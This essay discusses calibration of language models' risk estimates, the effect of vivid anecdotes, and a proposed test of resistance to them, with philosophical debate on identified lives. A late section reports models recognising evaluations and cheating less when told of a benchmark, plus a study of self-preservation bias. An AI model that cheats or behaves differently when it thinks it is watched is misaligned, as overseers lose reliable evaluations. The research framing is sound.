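An assistant that has the right facts still has to turn them into an estimate of risk, and a single estimate is hard to check. If the assistant puts a defendant's chance of violence at 2% and he goes on to kill someone, the estimate may still have been right, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A fair check needs many estimates and a record of what happened in each case.

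### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example that if 100 events are each given a probability of 0.7, 70 of them should happen. The same must hold for every other probability the forecaster uses. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort the forecasts into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each band with the share of events that happened. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band, is the expected calibration error.

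Discrimination is the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is:

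*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term comes from the event's unpredictability, and the second is the penalty for stating any probability other than *p*. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) makes this point and adds that a lower calibration error does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score.

### An accurate average can hide overreaction

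Suppose an adviser assesses 1,000 defendants, each with a 2% chance of committing violence. The files on 100 of them contain vivid descriptions that carry no extra information about risk. The adviser says 20% for those 100 and 0% for everyone else. (The figures here and in the next few examples are invented.)

| Files | Defendants | Stated risk | Crimes the adviser expects | Crimes to expect at the true risk | Expected Brier score |
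|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 100 | 20% | 20 | 2 | 0.0520 |
| Plain | 900 | 0% | 0 | 18 | 0.0200 |
| All | 1,000 | 2% on average | 20 | 20 | 0.0232 |

The adviser overstated the risk tenfold for the vivid files and assigned no risk to the plain ones, where most of the crimes would occur. Comparing only the totals would hide both errors. A forecast of 2% for every file would have a better expected Brier score, 0.0196.

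Sorting the forecasts by value would reveal this adviser's error, because only about 2% of the defendants rated at 20% would commit violence. That check misses some other cases of overreaction. Suppose an adviser gives each of 200 defendants a 10% risk of violence. Half of them have vivid files and a true risk of 2%. The other half have plain files that mention an earlier threat, and their true risk is 18%. About 20 of the 200 will commit violence, so the 10% forecast is calibrated overall, although it is five times too high for the first half and much too low for the second. To find the error, an evaluator has to check calibration separately for vivid and plain files.

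Computer scientists call the general form of this requirement multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. In one of their examples, a lender gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability may be right on average, but it harms the members who would repay. A multicalibrated predictor is approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups can overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to adjust an existing predictor to meet this standard without making it less accurate.

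Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, say that companies have made little use of such methods, partly because someone has to specify the groups by hand. To apply them to stories, someone would have to label each description as vivid or plain before the outcome is known. Otherwise, a file that became vivid only because the defendant killed someone would belong to a group in which the risk is 100%.

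*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models, with groups based on the prompt and the response. It adjusts scores that estimate, for example, whether an answer contains a hallucination, so that they are calibrated within a topic such as medicine. Prompts that contain a vivid story could form another group.

### Always repeating the base rate

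An adviser can be perfectly calibrated without helping a judge decide which defendants need supervision. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 defendants have made threats and have a risk of 11%, while the other 900 have a risk of 1%. The overall rate is still 2%, so an adviser who says 2% for everyone is perfectly calibrated and avoids overreacting to stories, but gives both groups the same risk. An adviser who said 11% for the first group and 1% for the second would be just as well calibrated and far more useful. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same criticism of predictors that give everyone in a group the group's average.

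Multicalibration can also rule out this failure. If the groups include defendants who have made threats, an adviser who says 2% for them fails the check. If the groups also include vivid files, so does an adviser who says 20% for vivid files with a true risk of 2%.

The more informative adviser's expected Brier score is 0.0187, only slightly better than the 0.0196 for repeating the base rate. Differences in the score are small when events are rare, which can hide serious errors. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and a model estimates it at 1 in 100, the model exaggerates the danger tenfold, but its expected Brier score rises by only 0.00008. A model could therefore do well on a general forecasting benchmark and still frighten people about rare crimes.

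### Probability, harm and recommendation

Advice about a danger usually covers how likely it is, how bad it would be and what to do about it. Calibration in the strict sense applies only to the probability estimate. An adviser can also check some predictions about harm, such as how long victims will spend in hospital, against outcomes. But no record of outcomes can show whether a month in hospital is worse than a month in jail.

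A recommendation depends on that comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime that detention would prevent. Let *H* be the harm of the crime, and *D* the harm of jailing someone who would have committed none. On this simple view, detention is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

At a risk of 2%, detention is justified only if the crime is more than 49 times as bad as a needless detention. A legislator who thinks it is 20 times as bad will favour release, and one who thinks it is 100 times as bad will favour detention. They can agree on the probability and every other fact, so counting crimes will not settle their disagreement.

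A model that changes its recommendation after reading a story may still be estimating the risk correctly. A victim's account may show that the harm is worse than the figures suggested, which is a reason to raise the estimate of harm, *H*, without changing the probability, *p*. If an assistant states its probability, its view of the harm and its recommendation separately, the user can see which the story affected.

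Zhang and colleagues caution that consistent advice can still be wrong. For example, an adviser could estimate every 2% risk at 20%, however the user words the question.

Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. On events after the training data ended, the four Claude models' errors had an average correlation of 0.75. When one Claude model was badly wrong about a question, the others usually were too, so asking a second one would add little independent evidence.

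### When the prompt gives the numbers

Some tests of calibration put all the necessary numbers in the prompt. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The probability of drawing red is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%. Lovering and colleagues tested twelve models, and told the instruction-tuned versions to match their probabilities to the numbers. On the marble problems, a crude rule of giving 70% to the more common colour came closer to the right probabilities than any of these models did.

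Like the probabilities for the names of diseases, these are next-word probabilities, not estimates of risk. If someone had asked GPT-4o for the chance of red, it might have answered "about 50%". The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting benchmarks compare stated probabilities with what later happened. Li and colleagues gave models only the question, with no way to search for information. On events after the training data ended, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Assigning every question the overall frequency of "yes" as its probability would have produced a score of 0.216, so the models' forecasts contained some information about individual questions, but not much.

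Li and colleagues also split the score for Claude Opus into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The model's calibration error was 0.012. Its resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events with different frequencies, was 0.034. The uncertainty, which is the score for always stating the overall frequency, was 0.215. Adding the calibration error to the uncertainty and subtracting the resolution gives the model's score of 0.193. Removing all the calibration error would have improved the score only to 0.181. The model had no access to news or data, and its larger weakness was in separating more likely events from less likely ones.

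Calibration was worse at the extremes in an earlier test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, and told the models to be calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, barely better than the 0.24 it would have received for always stating the overall frequency. Of the 36 events to which it gave about a 5% chance, 19% happened, and of the 20 to which it gave about a 95% chance, 70% happened. The groups are small, but the results suggest that the model was overconfident in its near-certain forecasts.

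Systems designed for forecasting now do much better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable, because some sets are harder. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute cautions that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024.

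*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Both contests measure overall accuracy, so they do not isolate calibration. The leading system on ForecastBench also searches for current information and combines several models, which an ordinary chat assistant may not do when a worried user asks about crime.

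### What news and detail do to confidence

The closest evidence on how stories affect models' risk estimates comes from *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026). Lu and Zhang gave small open models 500 forecasting questions, with and without relevant news articles. Only 15% of the events happened, but Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast was 33% without the articles and 49% with them.

The articles did contain useful information, since the model ranked events slightly better with them (AUC rose from 0.707 to 0.722). But it became much worse at judging how likely the events were (calibration error rose from 0.183 to 0.343, and the Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250). Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern. Case selection may be part of the reason, since newspapers are more likely to report signs that something might happen than to report that nothing happened.

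Qwen's average forecast fell to 39% when Lu and Zhang told it to pay attention to base rates and discount speculation, and also filtered the articles more strictly. Because they made both changes together, the improvement cannot be credited to the instruction alone. Larger models may handle news better. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that news improved some forecasts and worsened others, and lists overreliance on rumours and on recent events among the reasons.

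Detail can also increase a model's confidence without making it more accurate. In *From Evidence to Belief*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered science questions using passages that contained the correct answer. They expressed more confidence after highly detailed passages than after general ones, but their accuracy was, if anything, lower. Vivid anecdotes are usually detailed, so they might have a similar effect.

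False explanations had a stronger effect on GPT-3.5 in a set of arithmetic problems. Its average confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly, from 92% to 88%, but its accuracy was only 17%. These are older models, and they rated their confidence in their own answers, not the risk of an event. Nobody appears to have measured the calibration of models' risk estimates separately for vivid and plain cases.

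### Answering a frightened user

A sound estimate can still mislead if the user misunderstands it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) describe a proposal to reduce base-rate neglect by stating risks as counts, such as "one out of 1,000" instead of "0.1%". In their own study, 46 people used an AI adviser to distinguish between colds, influenza and dengue fever. An adviser trained on too many dengue cases could worsen the participants' neglect of base rates, while one trained on balanced data could reduce it. The study was small, but it suggests that an assistant's errors about frequency can add to those of its users.

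Counts also need the right denominator. The share of released defendants who commit violence is relevant to a policy on release, but a particular resident's chance of becoming a victim is a different figure, and a frightened person may want to know both.

Suppose a user writes that a man awaiting trial has stabbed their neighbour. They no longer feel safe, and they ask whether the city should jail all defendants until trial. The assistant has found last year's figures (invented here) for a city of one million people. A good answer might be:

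> I'm so sorry about your neighbour. It makes sense that you feel unsafe after an attack so close to home. Last year, the city released 10,000 people before trial, and 10 of them, or 1 in 1,000, were charged with a serious violent crime while they were out. If each crime had one victim, about 1 in 100,000 residents was hurt in this way. With so few cases, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 18 per 10,000 people released, and the count leaves out unreported crimes. Your own risk may also be different, and if you have reason to fear a particular person, I'd encourage you to tell the police. What happened to your neighbour shows how terrible these crimes are, but we can't learn much from one attack about how common they are, because it could happen whether the rate was high or low. The case might still reveal a mistake that the city can fix. For example, if the man had threatened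 someone and the court never found out, other dangerous people may be getting released in the same way. Jailing all 10,000 people might have prevented those 10 crimes, but it would also have meant jailing 9,990 people who weren't charged with one. Whether that is worth it depends on how you weigh those harms. You could also ask the city about narrower changes, such as closer checks on people who have made threats.

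## How resistance could be tested

A fair test has to vary how vivid a case is separately from how strong it is as evidence. Real news stories are a poor source of such cases, because the most shocking ones are often those that journalists searched hardest to find. An experimenter therefore has to write the cases and decide how each one was found. The design proposed below combines methods that researchers have used separately.

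### Writing the questions

The release programme from the section on single cases can serve as the first topic. Each prompt explains that a state runs many local programmes of 10,000 defendants each. In the dangerous ones, 5 in 1,000 defendants commit a serious violent crime, and in the safe ones 1 in 1,000 do. The prompt then describes a crime by one defendant and asks for the probability that his programme is dangerous. Four features vary independently:

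- The base rate, meaning the share of programmes that are dangerous, is 20% or 50%.
- A clerk either drew the defendant's file at random or searched all 10,000 files for a serious crime and passed on the first one found. The likelihood ratio is 5 for the random draw and about 1 for the search.
- The account of the crime is plain or vivid.
- The case supports jailing more defendants or jailing fewer. In the second version, the programme holds defendants in jail, the harm is a serious assault on one of them, and the numbers stay the same.

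This gives 16 prompts, and the experimenter would repeat the pattern for other topics, such as vaccines and policing. The clerk passes on the first serious crime found instead of the worst because the worst of 50 crimes tends to be more shocking than the worst of 10. If the clerk passed on the worst crime, its severity would be weak evidence about the crime rate, and the likelihood ratio would no longer be 1.

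The plain and vivid accounts should have the same length and contain the same facts. These two have 34 words each:

> A man released in March to await trial entered a woman's home one night in June and stabbed her. She was 34 and had a six-year-old son. She died in hospital two days later.

> A man released in March to await trial entered a 34-year-old woman's home one night in June and stabbed her. She died in hospital two days later. She had a six-year-old son.

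Such pairs are hard to write, and a model that does the rewriting needs supervision. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, turning an argument into a story added about 25 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. Vivid language added about nine, but only one of the models preserved the reasoning of every argument when using it.

Readers who do not know the purpose of the test should check each pair of accounts by listing the facts in each one and rating how striking it is. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used a similar approach, changing the emotional intensity of arguments while trying to preserve their meaning. In over half of its cases, the change did not affect people's judgments, so an experimenter can't assume that a more emotional text will be more persuasive.

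### Reading the answers

The analysis adds two terms to the weighted form of Bayes' rule from the first section:

log posterior odds = *k* + *a* × log prior odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio + *c* × vividness

Vividness is 1 for a vivid account and 0 for a plain one. The experimenter converts each stated probability to log odds and finds the values of *k*, *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the answers. For a model that follows Bayes' rule, *a* and *b* would be 1, and *c* and the constant *k* would be 0.

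Suppose a model's answer is 30% after a plain account of a case and 45% after a vivid account of the same case. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.82, a factor of 1.9. The vivid wording has had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, as if such wording were nearly twice as likely to come from a dangerous programme as from a safe one. *c* is the natural logarithm of 1.9, or about 0.65.

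The change in log odds is a more consistent measure than the change in percentage points. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises an estimate of 50% to 66%, but raises an estimate of 0.1% only to 0.19%. For this reason, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses log odds to measure how much each experimental result affects a model's forecast.

Fixing the likelihood ratio in advance also avoids having to ask the model for it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that asking directly produced inflated ratios that often pointed in the wrong direction.

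Models may miss the target for *b* even when the cases are plain. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared how much pretrained models changed their beliefs with how much their own probabilities implied they should. Larger models were more consistent, but the slope relating actual to expected changes was below 1 in every model. According to the paper, its choice of evidence may be partly responsible.

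A separate comparison should test whether the political direction of the case matters. If vividness has the same effect whether the victim is a murdered woman or an assaulted prisoner, the model is probably responding to vividness itself. If vividness has an effect in only one of these cases, the model may be influenced more by stories that favour one side.

The experimenter should also decide beforehand how small *c* must be for a model to pass. Chandramouli and Gernand set a threshold of 10 percentage points in a written plan before collecting most of their data, and required the whole 95% confidence interval to fall within it. A similar rule here could require the effect of vividness to be equivalent to a likelihood ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, which would move an estimate of 30% by no more than about five points. Failing to find an effect would not be enough, because a very small experiment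 could miss a real one.

### Why a test of vividness alone fails

The table shows how four imaginary advisers would answer when the base rate is 20%.

| Adviser | Search, plain | Search, vivid | Random draw, plain | Random draw, vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 20% | 20% | 56% | 56% |
| Ignores every case | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Treats every case as a random draw | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
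| Gives vividness a likelihood ratio of 1.9 | 20% | 32% | 56% | 70% |

A test that compared only plain and vivid accounts would catch the last adviser but pass the two in the middle, because both have *b* = 0. Those two differ only in the constant *k*. One ignores every case (*k* = 0) and is therefore useless when a case is informative. The other treats every case as a random draw (*k* = 1.6) and would become alarmed about any large programme as soon as a newspaper searched its files.

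A model that ignored every story it read would get a perfect score on some existing questions. For example, Knipper and colleagues present a friend's alarming story about a flight, then ask whether flying or driving is safer, and count only "driving" as biased.

### Questions that are too familiar or too easy

A model may answer well-known problems, such as the lawyer-engineer or disease problem, from memory. Using new topics and figures, especially unpublished ones, makes this less likely. Knipper and colleagues generated 25 versions of each scenario by filling in different details, but a model could still recognise the underlying puzzle.

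A model can treat even an unfamiliar question as a routine calculation if the question states every number. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, models read some evidence and then received more. Each model added the old and new counts and calculated a single proportion in 94% to 99% of its written reasoning. A model that handles the release programme in the same way may get *c* = 0 because it recognised an exercise in probability. It could still be swayed by a user who tells the story in passing and leaves the statistics in an attached report, so the test needs a second version that presents the same facts that way.

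Answers of 0% or 100% cause a different problem, because their log odds are infinite and can't enter the calculation. When Vitali and Banaji asked about occupations, the likelihoods that the models gave implied infinite likelihood ratios in 99.0% of cases for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Claude. In the proposed test, the correct answers lie between 20% and 83%, which leaves room for errors in both directions. Rare harms need a different response format, such as a number out of 100,000, because a model might round both 0.1% and 0.19% to zero.

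### Wording and repeated answers

A result may depend on incidental features of the prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) discusses an experiment in which models' answers to moral dilemmas were as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) examines the same problem in personality tests by varying the instructions that come with each question.

Rewording the prompts can change whether a model passes. Chandramouli and Gernand found that GPT-4.1's sensitivity to gain and loss wording fell within their threshold once the model could read four information cards. With paraphrased scenarios included, two cards were enough. In the proposed test, several people should write versions of each prompt, and the experimenter should estimate *c* separately for each person's set. If the estimates differ, the result depends on the wording at least as much as on the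 model.

Repeating a prompt shows how much a model's answers vary by chance. The difference between two runs of the same plain account is a baseline for the difference between plain and vivid accounts. This check is still needed at temperature 0, because model outputs can still vary.

But as with Raiyan's donations, repetition adds little evidence when a model always gives the same answer. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models rated the credibility of a scientist and a spiritual leader. In one format, the 301 trials for each set of statements were four prompts repeated many times, and the answers hardly varied. The two largest differences arose because Qwen and Llama gave the scientist's original statements the lowest possible rating every time. To find out whether an effect holds for policy in general, an experimenter should add more topics before running more repeats.

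### Probabilities and advice

A model can give a sound probability and still base its advice on the story. The experimenter should therefore use the same cases in separate conversations that end with an open question, such as whether the state should keep the programme. There is no correct recommendation, but the model should give the same answer for plain and vivid accounts of the same case. It should also treat a case drawn at random as stronger evidence against the programme than one found by searching.

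Requiring a choice between "keep" and "end" would make scoring easier but could misrepresent the answers users receive. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared forced choices with free-form answers on policy questions. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side when forced to, but 89% of its free-form answers reached no verdict, compared with 5% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. A forced choice could therefore reveal a preference that Claude would seldom express to a user.

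The same study shows why the prompt must not suggest what the user wants to hear. On a common scale, the influence on GPT-5.6 Terra's policy advice was 2.75 for the user's stated leaning and 0.19 for the model's own position. A user who tells a harrowing story about a murder may appear to favour detention, so a model might change its advice to please the user rather than because the story was vivid. Putting the story in a clerk's report and having the user ask a neutral question would reduce this problem.

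Tests also need a way to score free-form answers. Knipper and colleagues used software to find each possible answer in the text and check whether the surrounding words were positive or negative. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* used a language model as a judge and had a second model from another company rescore every answer. The two sets of scores agreed closely overall (a correlation of .94), but the effect of distress on Gemini Flash was 19.8 points in one set and 13.2 in the other.

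Judges, human or model, could also be swayed if an answer repeats the vivid details. To guard against this, someone could extract only the recommendation and the reasons for it, so that the judge does not see the anecdote.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may answer more carefully than it would for a real user. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

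A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks with possible safety hazards. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially changed its success rate. Naming the wrong purpose had the opposite effect from naming the right one.

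Other experiments found that a general notice was enough to change models' behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models a prompt was designed to test their behaviour greatly reduced the bias they showed in a task about donations. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes adding one line about a benchmark to a task that allowed cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which comes from a single task, tentative.

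These notices, unlike Hsu and Arnesen's general one, mentioned behaviour, which may have hinted at the purpose of the test. That could explain the conflict, although the models and tasks also differed. The proposed test is vulnerable either way, because a murder story next to a base rate looks like a textbook question about base-rate neglect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had a similar problem. Its prompts never mentioned self-preservation, but some models inferred the subject and adjusted their answers, so the study may have underestimated the bias.

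An experimenter can make the questions less conspicuous by building them into real requests. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. An experimenter could add a story and a statistic to conversations like these that are already about policy.

It also helps to measure how obvious the test's purpose is to a model. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) asked models whether each questionnaire item measured a particular trait. Similarly, a model could read one of the 16 prompts in a new conversation and say what the prompt seems to test.

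Finally, some prompts could state that they test for the influence of vivid stories. If this notice removed an effect seen with the ordinary prompts, the model was probably not correcting for it without the notice. If *c* was close to 0 with and without the notice, the model might be resistant, or it might have guessed the purpose of the ordinary prompts. The realistic conversations are also necessary to distinguish these explanations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) asks Anthropic for this kind of evidence. The company linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but according to cheema it gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

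### Thorstad's defence of apparent biases

A model could pass all these checks and still be unfairly accused of bias. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that the evidence for many alleged biases in models is weaker than it looks. On his account, an answer is biased only if a person giving the same answer would violate a genuine standard of reasoning. Using relevant information doesn't violate such a standard, so a critic has to show that the model gave the information too much weight.

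Thorstad argues that one alleged bias is a sensible use of a base rate. Lin and Ng (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of pairs of drugs, 85.2% of which reported no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms in some descriptions with "N/A". Because there were five possible labels, they expected an unbiased model to choose each one 20% of the time, and they treated any departure as availability bias. After the full training, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, 52 points more than they expected. Thorstad replies that when a description contains no useful information, the model should fall back on what it has learned about drugs in general. By that standard, GPT-3 relied on the base rate too little, since it chose "no interaction" less often than the label appeared in its training data.

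In another example, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) placed tempting but incorrect solutions before programming problems and found that models copied parts of them. Thorstad points out that these solutions resembled correct ones and that programmers rarely try to mislead the software helping them. The models could therefore reasonably treat the material as relevant. If a user describes a murder when asking about bail, a model could reasonably treat the murder as relevant too.

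The proposed test answers much of this argument. The prompt fixes the likelihood ratio, so the experimenter knows how much the case should influence the model's answer and can identify overuse. If the model's answers to the paired accounts differ, the difference cannot come from relevant facts about the crime, because both accounts contain the same facts.

The presumption of relevance is harder to rule out, because a model might take vivid prose as a sign that the writer considers the programme dangerous. Some prompts could state that software chose each report's style at random. If vividness then had no effect, the model had probably been drawing an inference about the writer. Such an inference would not justify any effect that remained. The experimenter should leave the statement out of the other prompts, because it might reveal the purpose of the test.

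Thorstad also argues that errors in laboratory tests do not show how a model performs where people use it, which is another reason to include realistic conversations. He lists base-rate neglect and framing effects among the alleged biases that still need assessment, and he does not claim that every alleged bias is reasonable.

### Detecting a persuasive passage

A possibly simpler test is whether a model can recognise writing that exploits a bias. Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested this in *BAIT* with 50 English news articles. Two trained annotators marked passages likely to trigger any of nine biases in a reader, including the identifiable-victim effect, and Fettach settled their disagreements. Six models then had to identify the triggers in each article and quote the passages responsible.

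The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed triggers and false alarms. After seeing ten annotated examples, the models scored 0.64 to 0.69 at naming the triggers in an article, close to the 0.75 that the annotators got when they were scored against each other. At finding the passages, the best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the annotators.

The models did especially badly at locating identifiable-victim passages, with an average score of 0.09. Only seven articles contained this trigger, so the figure is imprecise. The models also had only a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a full codebook.

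Many of the models' errors came from treating a superficial feature as proof of manipulation. The models found negativity bias in an average of 39 articles, compared with 23 in the final annotations. All six models flagged a plain report of a death toll in an article with no triggers.

Detection and resistance are different abilities. A model could correctly label the story of the murdered woman as an identifiable-victim trigger and still raise its risk estimate from 30% to 45%. It is also possible for a model to ignore the story's style when estimating the risk but fail to identify the passage that would move a human reader. The annotators judged what would probably influence a typical reader, but they did not measure any reader's response.

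A passage, such as a vivid report of a randomly drawn case, can also be both a trigger and good evidence. A model that discounted every passage it flagged would miss this evidence and, given the errors in *BAIT*, might also discount the death toll.

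## Whether assistants should be trained to resist vivid cases

If a developer runs the test from the previous section and finds that vivid accounts raise a model's estimates, they could train the model until it gives the same answer for plain and vivid accounts of the same crime. Whether that would improve the model's advice depends on what else the training changes, and on whether the person in a story has a special claim to help.

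### Repeated errors and selected stories

A model that overreacts to a murder repeats the error with everyone who asks it about bail that week. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call for restraint because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

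People with an agenda could also exploit the weakness. In the section on single cases, an analyst thinks a release programme has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Even if the programme is safe, a campaign group that searches all the files will almost certainly find five serious crimes to publicise. A model that treats each story as a random draw, without allowing for the search, will multiply the odds of danger by 5 for each story. This raises them from 1:4 to about 781:1, so the model becomes almost certain that the programme is dangerous. Every story could be true, and the group would only have to publish them once, on pages that the model's search tool finds.

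But training also reaches every user. If a developer overcorrects, the model will dismiss good evidence as widely as it once exaggerated bad evidence.

### Harms that nobody has counted

A single case can reveal harms that statistics miss. Suppose a jail reports only two assaults on prisoners a year because its guards rarely file reports. A mother writes to an assistant that other inmates have beaten her son three times since March and that staff told him not to complain. A model trained to put figures before stories might tell her that assaults there are rare, even though her account is evidence that the figure is wrong. People whom official counts miss are the most likely to get such a reply, because they have little evidence besides their own accounts.

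A supporter of training can answer that this model learned the wrong lesson. Resisting vividness means giving the mother's letter the same weight as a plain report of the beatings, and that weight should be substantial.

This is right in principle, but training may not teach a model the distinction. A reward for keeping the same answer after a shocking story would favour a model that ignores all such stories as much as one that weighs them properly, as would a test of vividness alone. Training would also need many examples in which the story should change the answer, such as a file drawn at random or a complaint that the official records omit. The developer would have to know the right answer to each example, which is possible for invented programmes with stated rates but rarely for real news.

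### Correcting beliefs and leaving the choice to the user

A third view is that the assistant should correct users' beliefs about how often things happen but let them decide how to weigh the interests of the people involved. The assistant would tell a user who thinks one in three released defendants turns violent that the figure is one in 1,000, but not how many needless detentions a prevented murder is worth.

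This may ask too little of users, since someone with accurate beliefs could still give a whole victims' fund to one family in the news. The assistant could ask whether the user would do the same for a bereaved family that no newspaper had covered, and not press further if the user still preferred the family in the news. Stopping there is reasonable only if a thoughtful person could believe that an identified person has a stronger claim than a statistical one, and philosophers disagree about this.

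### Identified and statistical lives

Schelling's 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, asked how to value a small reduction in risk, rather than the life of a particular person. He proposed looking at what the people at risk would pay for the reduction. To use invented figures, suppose better ventilation would cut each of 5,000 miners' chance of dying this year by 1 in 1,000, and each miner would pay $1,000 for it. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent about five deaths, or $1 million per death. This puts a price on statistical lives, but it does not imply that a company should spend no more than $1 million to rescue a miner trapped underground.

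Many people would spend far more, out of a felt duty to save an identifiable person from avoidable death with little regard for cost. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen named this impulse the "rule of rescue" in 1986. Public bodies differ on whether to follow it. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, declined to adopt the rule in its 2008 guidance because money spent on a rescue can't be spent on other patients. The Australian committee that recommends drugs for public subsidy gives the rule some weight in exceptional cases.

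The philosopher Johann Frick has developed an argument for favouring the trapped miner. It relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that people must be able to justify their principles to each person affected. Under this theory, people compare individuals' objections without adding them together. Frick judges each objection by the person's prospects at the time of the decision, so a small risk of death supports only a weak objection.

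Suppose the mining company can afford the rescue or the ventilation, but not both. If it chooses the ventilation, the trapped miner can object that he is almost certain to die. If it chooses the rescue, each of the other miners can object only to an extra risk of 1 in 1,000. The trapped miner has by far the strongest objection, even though the ventilation would save about five lives and the rescue one.

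Critics reply that about five of those miners really will die, and each will lose as much as the trapped miner would have. It is hard to see why their claims should be weaker because nobody can name them yet. Frick regards contractualism as only part of morality, and he accepts that the number of lives at stake can outweigh it. *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, includes his essay on whether to spend money on treating HIV or preventing it, along with essays that take other views. Marcel Verweij, for example, tries to base the rule of rescue on group solidarity instead of individual claims.

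Even if Frick is right, his argument only supports favouring people who face a large risk, whether or not anyone knows their names. Many of the children counted in the famine figures may have been in as much danger as Rokia, and the argument gives no reason to prefer her to them.

In the bail debate, comparing individual objections could even count against the story. In the example from the section on calibration, jailing all 10,000 defendants would make jail certain for each of them and spare each resident a risk of about 1 in 100,000. The defendants therefore have the strongest individual objections, unless a criminal charge greatly weakens a person's claim to liberty. No new policy can save a murdered woman, even if everyone knows her name, and nobody can name the people it would save.

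The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings is a poor guide to policy. He compares empathy to a spotlight that lights a few people and leaves the rest in the dark. One of his examples closely resembles the bail case. In 1987 Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who had failed to return from temporary release in Massachusetts, raped a woman and attacked her fiancé. The crime discredited the release programme, but Bloom cites evidence that the programme may have reduced crime overall. If so, it spared some people from attack, but nobody could feel for them because nobody knew who they were. Bloom recommends combining reasoning about consequences with compassion, meaning concern for others that doesn't require sharing their feelings.

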